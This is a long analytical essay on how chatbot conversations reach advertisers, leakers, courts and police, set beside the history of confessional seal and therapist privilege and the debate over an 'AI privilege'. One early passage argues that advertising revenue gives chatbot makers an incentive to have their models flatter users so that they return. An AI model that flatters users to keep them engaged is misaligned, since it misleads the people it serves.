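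The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. OpenAI has kept its ban on advertisements near sensitive topics, and there is no public evidence that an advertiser has changed an answer. But advertising has spread to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and bids now help decide which advertisement comes first. Hitzig was predicting what would happen once the company depended on advertising money, so she too would have expected a cautious start.

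Her argument also doesn't require OpenAI to break a promise. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that took their side in a quarrel and were more willing to return to them. A company that earns money from each ad view has a reason to bring people back, and flattery would do that without advertisers influencing the answers. Subscriptions create a similar incentive, though a subscriber who asks twice as many questions costs the company more without paying more.

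Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads and would clearly tell users if that changed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated that Claude has no ads and that the company doesn't sell users' data. Both companies can change these policies.

A policy change can also affect what people have already disclosed. A man who told ChatGPT in 2024 that he gambled did so before it carried advertisements, and OpenAI's help page gives no cutoff date that would exclude older saved memories from being used to choose which advertisements he sees.

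### Meta's use of AI conversations

Meta went further than OpenAI in one respect. On 1 October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the advertisements, posts and videos they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

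Meta does not use conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target advertisements. Like OpenAI's list, this one leaves out debts and marriages. Meta did not say whether it would also exclude the listed subjects when choosing posts and videos. Someone who confides in Meta AI about an eating disorder might not see an advertisement for diet pills, but the announcement doesn't rule out showing them more videos about dieting.

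Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but Meta didn't mention a way to keep AI conversations out of the system altogether. Conversations on WhatsApp don't affect Meta's other apps unless the user has linked the accounts. The Deep View reported that the change would not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea because of their privacy laws, which suggests that Meta can run the chatbot without the change.

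That December, Meta also removed a promise from Facebook's policy, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. The policy had said that the company would not share identifying information such as usernames with third parties unless users included it in their messages. The removal does not prove that Meta started sharing usernames, but users could no longer point to the promise if it did.

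Church law would have judged these uses differently in different centuries. Canon 984 forbids uses that harm the penitent, so it might allow an advertisement for hiking boots, which does no harm. The decree of 1682 forbade any use that would displease the penitent. Tran and colleagues found that people disliked the idea of companies passing on their chats for advertising, so the decree would probably have forbidden much of this business.

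### Shared links, small apps and browser extensions

People have also lost control of their conversations in ways that no privacy policy was meant to allow. ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a web link to it, and in 2025 OpenAI added a box they could tick to let search engines find the page. That July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 such conversations, some of them intimate. OpenAI removed the option after a public outcry. Some of the users who ticked the box had probably only meant to send the link to a friend.

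King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines list conversations that users of its chatbot, Nova, had shared, although it removed the users' names.

Larger leaks have come from small companies. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages from more than 400,000 people on an unprotected server. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from over 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, because its makers had set up their database badly. Such apps often send messages to a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and keep their own copy, which the larger company's security does not protect. In both cases researchers proved that strangers could read the messages, but not that anyone had used them for blackmail.

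Browser extensions, small programs added to a web browser, can copy a conversation before it reaches the chatbot company. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension that promised to protect the privacy of its roughly six million users, had been copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since an update in July. Related extensions brought the total to more than eight million users. The evidence for the copying is strong because Koi found it in the extensions' code, but the total includes people who never used a chatbot. The publisher had mentioned the collection in its privacy policy and shared the data with an affiliated company for marketing analysis. Most users had installed the extension before the update and had no particular reason to reread the policy.

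In these cases, people were exposed without anyone deciding to betray a particular person. A gossiping priest usually knew whose secret he was telling, but someone who sets up a database badly can expose millions of people without having read anything they wrote.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may find out more about how the large companies behave. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection probe begun that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. A subpoena can reach internal records that outside researchers never see, though it is not a finding that a company broke the law. The penalties can also go beyond a fine. King and colleagues note that the FTC had previously made three companies that trained AI systems on personal information, none of them a large chatbot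 developer, delete both the data and the algorithms.

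## Court and police files: when conversations leave the company

Police and opposing lawyers usually get chatbot conversations from the user's own phone or computer, without asking the company. Courts have also ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations, and OpenAI has reported some users to the FBI on its own initiative.

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that a Washington Post review of public records and local news found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the review could find only cases in which somebody had described the log in public, and neither police nor the parties to a civil suit have to present everything they collect. Lawyers also tend to quote a conversation when it hurts the other side. These cases prove that outsiders do read people's conversations,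 but not how often.

| Route | Example | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the user's consent | a student suspected of damaging cars in Missouri | his phone |
| Discovery in a civil suit | a tyre salesman in Michigan | his devices |
| Search warrant | Bradley Heppner, accused of fraud in New York | devices in his home |
| Legal demand to the company | the New York Times's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI's stored logs |
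| Report by the company | a stalker in Florida | OpenAI's scans of conversations |

### Phones and lawsuits

Late one night in August 2025, someone damaged 17 cars in a car park at Missouri State University. At about 3:47 a.m., a student there asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in if he had smashed several cars. He later asked whether there was "any way they could know it was me". Police woke him the following month, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They arrested him several days later because of those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge gave him five years' probation.

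He could have refused. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally lets people turn down a search of their phone unless the police have a warrant. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent anyway. He also said chatbot logs make such good evidence because users typically supply the background and their reason for asking, while a list of web searches leaves room for innocent explanations.

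In a civil suit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A Michigan company sued a tyre salesman who had left for a rival, alleging that he had solicited its customers. After several months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search found that after the suit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, and whether it could do so under a court order. His former employer accused him of tampering with evidence. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

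In 2023 a teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, arguing that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. Through the lawsuit he lost control of his intimate conversations with ChatGPT, which defence lawyers put on the public record. In one, from October 2024, when he was 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement and his happiness. By late July 2026 his lawyers had settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, partly because they doubted that he could get through a long trial. One of his lawyers said the logs had no bearing on the outcome.

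People who sue over psychological harm are especially exposed in this way, because the court has to assess their state of mind. R.K.C.'s father was exposed too, although he had confided nothing to a chatbot.

### The ruling in *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and he later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home under a warrant and seized devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

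His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. The first covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The second covers material prepared for a legal case, mainly to shield a lawyer's thinking. On 10 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither applied. He gave his reasons a week later in *Memorandum* (Rakoff, 2026), noting that the question appeared to be new in American courts.

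He had three grounds for refusing attorney-client privilege:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't privileged either, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.
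2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 told users that the company collected their messages and Claude's replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could do so in a legal dispute even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and if he had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege over that as well.
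3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff thought this a closer question, because Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. If they had told him to, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. But he acted on his own, and Claude itself told the government, when asked, that it wasn't a lawyer and couldn't give formal legal advice.

The work-product claim failed for a similar reason. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and they conceded that the reports influenced their strategy later but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

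The first ground was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege, and it seems sound. The second is more doubtful. Until August 2025 Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if users opted in, so the remark about training may not have applied to all of Heppner's conversations. Email companies also store messages and can disclose them to the authorities, yet clients who email their lawyers normally keep the privilege. One could answer that an email company carries the message to a lawyer, whereas Heppner's messages stopped at Anthropic's computers.

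The second ground also means that the more freedom a company reserves for itself in its terms, the less confidentiality its users can claim in court, and most users have never read those terms.

One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same district, which held that work-product protection doesn't depend on a lawyer having directed the work. A judge who followed *Shih* could protect a litigant's conversations with a chatbot as work product while still refusing attorney-client privilege. The result might also change if a lawyer told the client to use a business version of a chatbot under a contract that restricts training and disclosure, according to *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*, an analysis by the law firm Venable.

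In response to the ruling, lawyers at other firms were telling clients not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants when their liberty was at stake, according to a Reuters report quoted in BeSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). Heppner stood trial that spring and was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

### Demands to the company

Governments also ask the companies directly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to requests from police and other agencies, as Waldvogel and De Vynck report. That was more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time:

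800,000,000 ÷ 80 = 10,000,000

Governments obtained data on about one weekly user in ten million. The figure leaves out searches of people's phones, which seem to be the more common route in criminal cases. It also doesn't separate conversations from basic account details such as an email address, though a single account can hold years of conversations.

By far the largest known demand came from newspapers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organizations joined it. They wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

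### The order to keep deleted conversations

In January 2025 the newspapers complained to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the evidence, that OpenAI was deleting logs. She refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the conversations that users had asked it to delete.

By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve the logs without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *Order*, told the company to preserve and segregate all logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

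OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused three days later. In June OpenAI (2025) objected to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and disregarded their choices. Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may well be true of some users, but the order also covered those who had deleted conversations because they were about an illness or an affair.

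The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. The company still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had identified.

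If a woman in Ohio had deleted a conversation about an abortion that June, OpenAI would have had to keep its copy after the agreement, but it could have erased the same conversation from a woman in Lyon. Neither woman would have had any connection to the newspapers or their articles.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read conversations, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts what followed. In July 2025 the newspapers asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the newspapers accepted but kept the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20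 million.

Wang included conversations that had nothing to do with the news because they were relevant to OpenAI's defence. The company argues that its use of the articles was "fair use", an exception to copyright, and these conversations can help to show what people normally use ChatGPT for. Wang thought the users were protected well enough because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the lawyers could do with the text.

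OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that Wang had given too little weight to the privacy of people who were not parties to the case, and relied on a 2010 decision about secretly recorded telephone calls. Stein rejected the comparison on 5 January 2026 because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him upholding Wang's rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a standard that did not require him to decide whether he would have made the same order himself. A month later, Rakoff cited Stein's decision against Heppner to support the view that people have no substantial privacy interest in what they tell a chatbot.

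Telling one company something is weak evidence that a user accepts others reading it. Tran and colleagues found that people's objections to sharing depended on whether they had agreed to it, and nobody had asked these users whether the newspapers' lawyers could read their conversations.

The sample was a random selection of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It left out business accounts. The law firm Anderson Kill says it also excluded temporary and deleted conversations, so deleting a conversation did keep it out of this part of the case.

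The chance that any one conversation was in the sample was small, but many people had hundreds. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the low end of "tens of billions", each had a chance of one in a thousand. For someone with 400 of them, the chance that at least one was in the sample was:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

With 50 billion conversations in the pool, it would fall to about 15%. Karnam and colleagues found personal information in 35% of the conversations they studied. At that rate, about 7 million of the 20 million conversations would have contained personal information before OpenAI removed it, though the study's donors were heavier users than most.

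Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired may read the sample. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop them from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant. Anderson Kill considers it unclear how well OpenAI removed the identifying details. Zaman and Garimella's tests give a reason for doubt, since their model often inferred a person's sex and country after software had removed explicit mentions of both.

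OpenAI also complained that Wang and the newspapers had relied on its rival Anthropic's agreement to hand over five million conversations in another case. Such a concession weakens the position of other companies that fight for their users' privacy.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, more than four times as many as in the batch it had fought over for months. The logs date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). According to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026), OpenAI had only recently discovered them, and Wang left the two sides to discuss how to protect the users.

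In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstruction. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and removed so much from the sample that it was "unusable". They also say that OpenAI already had large stores of searchable conversations without identifying details. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *OpenAI Hid Evidence in the ChatGPT Copyright Case*, writes that one store held about 78 million conversations and that OpenAI allegedly used it to check for infringement before the Times sued.

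These are one side's accusations, and much of the supporting testimony is redacted in the public copy. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. If the newspapers are right about the older store, OpenAI could have offered conversations it had already stripped of names, and its privacy warnings served partly to withhold evidence.

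But the users' interests don't match the newspapers' either. Heavy redaction protects users even when it ruins a sample for the lawyers, and users may have requested some of the deletions that the newspapers call destruction of evidence. Users had to rely on OpenAI to speak for them, and OpenAI had its own reasons for keeping the logs out of court.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

A company can also pass on a conversation without being asked. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers read what the software flags. If a reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company reports the user to the police, according to an April 2026 blog post quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck.

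Anthropic's rule is broader in one respect, because it covers property as well as people. The company may disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to either, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could therefore qualify under Anthropic's wording but perhaps not under OpenAI's.

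Companies use human reviewers partly because software makes mistakes. Reviewers can keep harmless people from being reported to the police, but they have to read those people's conversations to do so.

In the Florida case, the system worked as OpenAI intends. According to a police affidavit, a man in Palm Beach County began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He described waiting by her car to shoot her when she returned from volleyball practice. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted the local police in May. The police identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the break-up.

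The police arrested him that month for stalking and making electronic threats, citing his messages to her and to ChatGPT. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report may have prevented a murder. But the date the software first flagged him isn't public, so he may have kept describing the attack for weeks before anyone acted.

OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wrote that he wanted to hire a hit man to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI informed the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him.

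Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account for breaking its rules but decided not to report the conversations to the Canadian police. Sam Altman later apologized for not reporting them.

OpenAI had evidently judged the conversations serious enough for a ban but not for a report. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT under that account, but it doesn't warn anyone who may be in danger, and it may leave the company unable to see what the person plans next. A report might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would still have had to decide whether they had grounds to act.

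After that attack, as well as a shooting at Florida State University and the suicides of some heavy users, OpenAI said it would be more proactive about alerting the authorities. The blog post setting out its rule and the Florida stalking report both came after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI publishes figures on the accounts that governments ask about, but not on those it reports voluntarily. A spokesperson declined to tell the Post how many users the company had reported to the police, so outsiders can't tell how much its practice has changed.

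The company is under legal pressure to report more users to the police. Families of victims in both countries have sued it for inadequate safeguards, and Florida has also sued it and opened a criminal investigation. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State had discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for that attack. The company faces less pressure to avoid mistaken reports, because the people it reports by mistake may never learn why the police took an interest in them.

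## Secrecy against the duty to report: evidence from priests, therapists and chatbots

In July 1605 Henry Garnet, the head of the Jesuits in England, learned that a group of Catholics planned to blow up Parliament with the king inside. He did not tell the government, which discovered the Gunpowder Plot that November and executed him for treason the following May.

Garnet heard the details from another Jesuit, Oswald Tesimond, who had them from the plot's leader, Robert Catesby. According to the *Calendar of State Papers Domestic* (1857), a printed summary of English government papers, Garnet told his interrogators on 12 March 1606 that the news had come in confession, so he could not reveal it even to the Pope. He did try to prevent violence without giving anyone away. By his own account he urged Catesby not to act, and he asked Rome to forbid English Catholics to use force, without explaining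 what had alarmed him. The fifteenth-century lawyer William Lyndwood had advised confessors to do much the same.

It is doubtful whether Tesimond's disclosure to Garnet was a confession. WEHD's *Henry Garnet*, an old reference biography, reports that after his trial Garnet said he "could not certainly affirm" that Tesimond had meant it as one. New Advent reports that Catesby had agreed to let Tesimond tell Garnet, and that Garnet would be free to speak if the plot came out some other way. That sounds more like a consultation between colleagues. Garnet also knew something from outside confession, because Catesby had told him in 1604, without giving details, that he had a sure plot in hand.

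The government's account is no more reliable. On 9 March the king's chief minister, the Earl of Salisbury, wrote that Garnet admitted knowing of the plot but said he had argued against it. Ten days later Salisbury told the ambassador in Venice that Garnet thought the plot justifiable. Meanwhile, two men who had been listening in on Garnet in the Tower of London reported that he and a fellow prisoner had confessed to each other.

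If priests had regularly reported treason, Catesby might never have let Tesimond tell Garnet about the plot, and Garnet would have had no chance to argue against it. That makes it harder to say that Garnet should have spoken. Every duty to report raises the same difficulty, because it changes what people are willing to say. Its benefit therefore depends on how many of them keep talking.

### Privileges for priests and therapists

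In 1813 a New York court had to decide whether to punish Anthony Kohlmann, a Jesuit priest, for refusing to testify. A penitent had given him some stolen goods, which he returned to their owner. Prosecutors charged Daniel Philips and his wife with receiving the goods and called Kohlmann to say who had handed them over.

Mayor DeWitt Clinton, who presided, ruled in *People v. Philips* that the state constitution's guarantee of religious freedom protected Kohlmann. He reasoned that confession depended on secrecy, so forcing priests to testify would in effect abolish the sacrament. Four years later another New York court refused the same protection to a Protestant minister, whose church did not require confession. In 1828 the legislature passed a statute protecting clergy of any denomination whose rules or practice called for confession, and every American state now has some form of clergy privilege.

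The owner got his property back because somebody had confessed. Courts can easily overlook benefits like this when they consider how much evidence a privilege keeps from them.

Therapists had no privilege in the federal courts until 1996. The case involved Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer who had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker after shooting a man dead. The man's family sued and demanded the notes from the sessions. When Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, the trial judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt her case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

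In *Jaffee v. Redmond* the Supreme Court sided with Redmond by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege patients would not make most of the damaging statements. He also refused to let judges weigh each case separately, because patients need to know in advance whether their words will stay confidential. A footnote allowed for a possible exception if serious harm could be prevented only by the therapist's disclosure.

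Stevens's argument depends on how many people the privilege persuades to talk. Suppose 100 patients would tell a therapist something damaging if they had a privilege, and only 20 would do so without one. With the privilege, the courts lose only 20 statements, because the other 80 would never have existed without it, and 80 people get better treatment. If 95 would have talked anyway, the courts lose 95 statements and the privilege helps five people. The Supreme Court had no such figures and relied on clinical opinion and on the fact that all fifty states had already adopted some form of privilege.

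In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom had a privilege. Chatbots could now be added to that list.

### The duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from abroad. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Poddar gave up therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her that October.

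The parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realizes, or ought to realize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. Most American states now require or allow such warnings.

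The Tarasoff case supports arguments for both secrecy and the duty to report. A telephone call to Tarasoff might have saved her. But Poddar's psychologist did break confidentiality by going to the police, and afterwards Poddar no longer saw the professional who knew most about his intentions.

The economist Griffin Edwards tried to measure the overall effect in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted different rules at different times, so he could compare the change in homicide rates where a mandatory duty came in with the change elsewhere over the same years. His statistical model, which economists call a fixed-effects model, also allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. In its simplest form the comparison is:

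effect = (change in states that adopted the duty) − (change in other states)

Edwards found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients with violent thoughts may keep quiet or stay away from therapy, and therapists may avoid taking them on.

That is a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, committed one homicide in ten. For the total to rise by 5%, their homicides would have to rise by half:

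5% ÷ 10% = 50%

States also didn't adopt these rules at random. A legislature might act after a notorious killing, when violence was already increasing. American homicide rates also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had nothing to do with therapists. Edwards had no records of what patients said or whether they left treatment. His study is a good reason to doubt that a duty to warn necessarily saves lives, but it is weak evidence for the 5% figure.

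In a smaller study published in 1991, Fred Berlin and two colleagues looked directly at what patients disclosed at a Johns Hopkins University clinic for sexual disorders before and after Maryland required psychiatrists to report child abuse that patients revealed in treatment. Disclosures of abuse that patients committed while in treatment fell from about 21 a year to zero. The law had not helped the authorities identify more abused children, and it seemed to keep undetected abusers from seeking treatment. The clinic's patients presumably knew exactly what the law required, so the effect would probably be smaller among people who had never heard of it.

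OpenAI's policy of reporting imminent and credible threats resembles a *Tarasoff* duty that the company imposed on itself. A therapist judging a threat has usually met the patient several times, but OpenAI's reviewers have only the text and can't easily tell a plan from a fantasy or the draft of a thriller. If the company reports more people after Tumbler Ridge, some users may stop typing their threats. How much that matters depends on whether ChatGPT can talk anyone out of violence, which nobody has measured.

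### Child abuse and the confessional

The pressure to make priests report what they hear comes mainly from inquiries into child sexual abuse. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which sat from 2013 to 2017, concluded that children had disclosed abuse in confession and that clergy had confessed to committing it to deal with their guilt. It recommended that the states make failure to report abuse a crime even when a priest had learned of it in confession.

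One case shows how little confession could do to stop an abuser. Michael McArdle, a former priest in Queensland convicted of abusing children, swore in an affidavit that he had confessed the abuse about 1,500 times, to some 30 priests over 25 years. The numbers are his own, and he had a reason to share the blame. But the researcher Marie Keenan heard similar accounts from nine Irish clergy who had abused children. Most had confessed the abuse, and they recalled only one occasion when a confessor pointed out that it was a crime.

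Australia's bishops accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations but rejected this one. They argued that abusers would stop confessing and that priests would lose the chance to urge them to turn themselves in. McArdle's account suggests that priests often wasted that chance. The bishops' argument is stronger for child victims, who may mention abuse in confession because they believe it is secret. A priest can then encourage the child to repeat it outside the confessional to someone who can act.

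Most Australian states and territories have since changed their laws. In Victoria and Queensland, a priest who conceals abuse he heard about in confession can go to prison for up to three years.

In October 2021, an independent French inquiry led by Jean-Marc Sauvé estimated from a survey of about 28,000 people that clergy had sexually abused 216,000 children since 1950 (range 165,000 to 270,000). The estimate doesn't show how often abuse came up in confession, but the inquiry asked the Church to tell priests that the seal of confession did not excuse them from reporting sexual violence against children. The head of the bishops' conference replied that the seal was stronger than the laws of the Republic. After the interior minister summoned him, he conceded that his wording had been clumsy.

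Washington State passed a law in May 2025 that added clergy to the people who must report child abuse, with no exception for confession, although lawyers kept their exception. A priest who stayed silent could face 364 days in jail and a fine of $5,000. The state's Catholic bishops sued, Orthodox churches brought a similar case, and the US Justice Department supported the churches. On 18 July, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge David Estudillo issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the state from applying it to confession. He thought the law probably violated religious freedom, partly because it treated clergy worse than other people who hear privileged information.

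The state settled that October. It agreed not to enforce the duty for anything clergy learn solely in confession, but kept the rest of the law. A priest in Washington therefore has to report abuse he hears about in ordinary conversation, but not abuse he hears about only in confession.

There is no good evidence that removing the exemption has led to reports. Australian governments don't publish a count of reports that began in confession, and no priest there is publicly known to have made one. A few reports could have gone unnoticed, since child-protection agencies keep their sources confidential and a priest who had broken the seal would be unlikely to disclose it. But the effect is probably very small, because church leaders have said that priests will not comply, a priest behind a screen may not know who is speaking, and prosecutors would need a witness to what he heard. The duty to report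 what clergy learn outside confession is likely to protect more children, because priests have no religious reason to disobey it.

### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, who compares chatbots with doctors and lawyers, called for an "AI privilege" on social media in June 2025, about three weeks after a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations. He makes exceptions for threats to life. He also later wrote that if a user under 18 was thinking of suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

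Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, suggested to Quartz a narrower privilege that might apply only where the chatbot had clearly announced that it was acting as a doctor or lawyer. Courts would then not have to treat a request for a recipe like a session with a psychiatrist. However, few companies would risk making such an announcement. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) describes how a start-up called DoNotPay planned to use smart glasses to tell defendants what to say in traffic court, but dropped the plan after several state bar associations objected that this was practising law without a licence.

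### Robbins's objections, and the replies

Robbins makes the fullest case against the idea in *Against an AI Privilege*. He first objects that existing privileges protect relationships with people who have duties. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose his licence, and a therapist may have to act when a patient threatens someone. A chatbot can't be disciplined, and the company behind it can rewrite its terms of service.

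This is a good argument against copying the lawyer's privilege as it stands. But spouses also have a privilege, and they don't need a licence for it. Lawmakers could also create the missing duties and make them a condition of the privilege. Robbins would have them create the duties without granting the privilege. He favours legal limits on how companies store and use sensitive conversations, with judges controlling access so that a court could still see the text when it really needed to.

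He also fears that a privilege would mostly shield the companies. Regulators and injured users need to see what a chatbot said, and a company accused of encouraging a suicide would want to use the privilege to withhold the conversation. The obvious reply is to give the privilege to the user alone. Roth and Wexler (2026) note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that only the client can waive a lawyer's privilege. A user who sued OpenAI could likewise waive the privilege and put the conversation before the court.

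That answers the objection when the user is a party to the case. It works less well in a suit like the newspapers' against OpenAI, where the evidence came from millions of users who were not parties. Nobody could ask them all for permission, so a privilege in their name would also have kept the evidence from the newspapers.

He also objects that people ask about a lease, a headache and a birthday card in the same conversation, and that courts couldn't sort billions of such exchanges by purpose. But courts would only have to sort the ones that somebody demanded in a lawsuit. Vyas proposes that both sides declare at the start how they have used AI and sort the material into three colours. Legal theories and strategy would be red and normally protected, plain facts would be green and normally open to the other side, and mixed cases would be yellow and go to a judge. This could work for twenty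 conversations, but it would be hard to do for twenty million.

Robbins also warns that people would try to shield evidence by pasting it into a chatbot and calling it privileged. Ordinary privilege law deals with much of this. A contract doesn't become secret because a client gives it to a lawyer, and the privilege doesn't cover advice sought in order to commit a crime or fraud. The student in Missouri who asked how much trouble he would be in for smashing several cars is a harder case, because he was asking about something he had already done, as people do when they consult lawyers.

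### Is the chatbot a tool?

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes an AI system for judges, think the argument about relationships rests on a mistaken premise. In their criticism of the *Heppner* ruling, summarized in eDiscovery Today's *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026), they regard a chatbot as a tool, like a calculator or a search engine. In their view, a client who uses one to organize a lawyer's advice hasn't disclosed it to anyone, and so hasn't given up attorney-client privilege.

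They propose three questions for deciding whether using a technology counts as telling a third party: whether it could testify, whether it could receive a subpoena as a legal person, and whether it could decide by itself to disclose the information. For a language model, the answer to all three is no. They add that prosecutors can use AI to prepare a case and keep their work protected, while a defendant who does the same creates a word-for-word record for the prosecution.

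The unfairness is real, but the test is applied only to the model, not to the company. OpenAI's employees can testify, courts have ordered the company to produce conversations, and it has reported users to the FBI on its own initiative, so for the company the answer to all three questions is yes. McCormack and Klapper's strongest reply would be that the same is true of email companies, and their customers don't lose the privilege.

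Privilege for an earlier conversation doesn't settle whether a new conversation about the same thing is privileged. Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and then writes the same thing in his diary. What he told the lawyer stays privileged, but police who find the diary may read it.

### Protection under existing law

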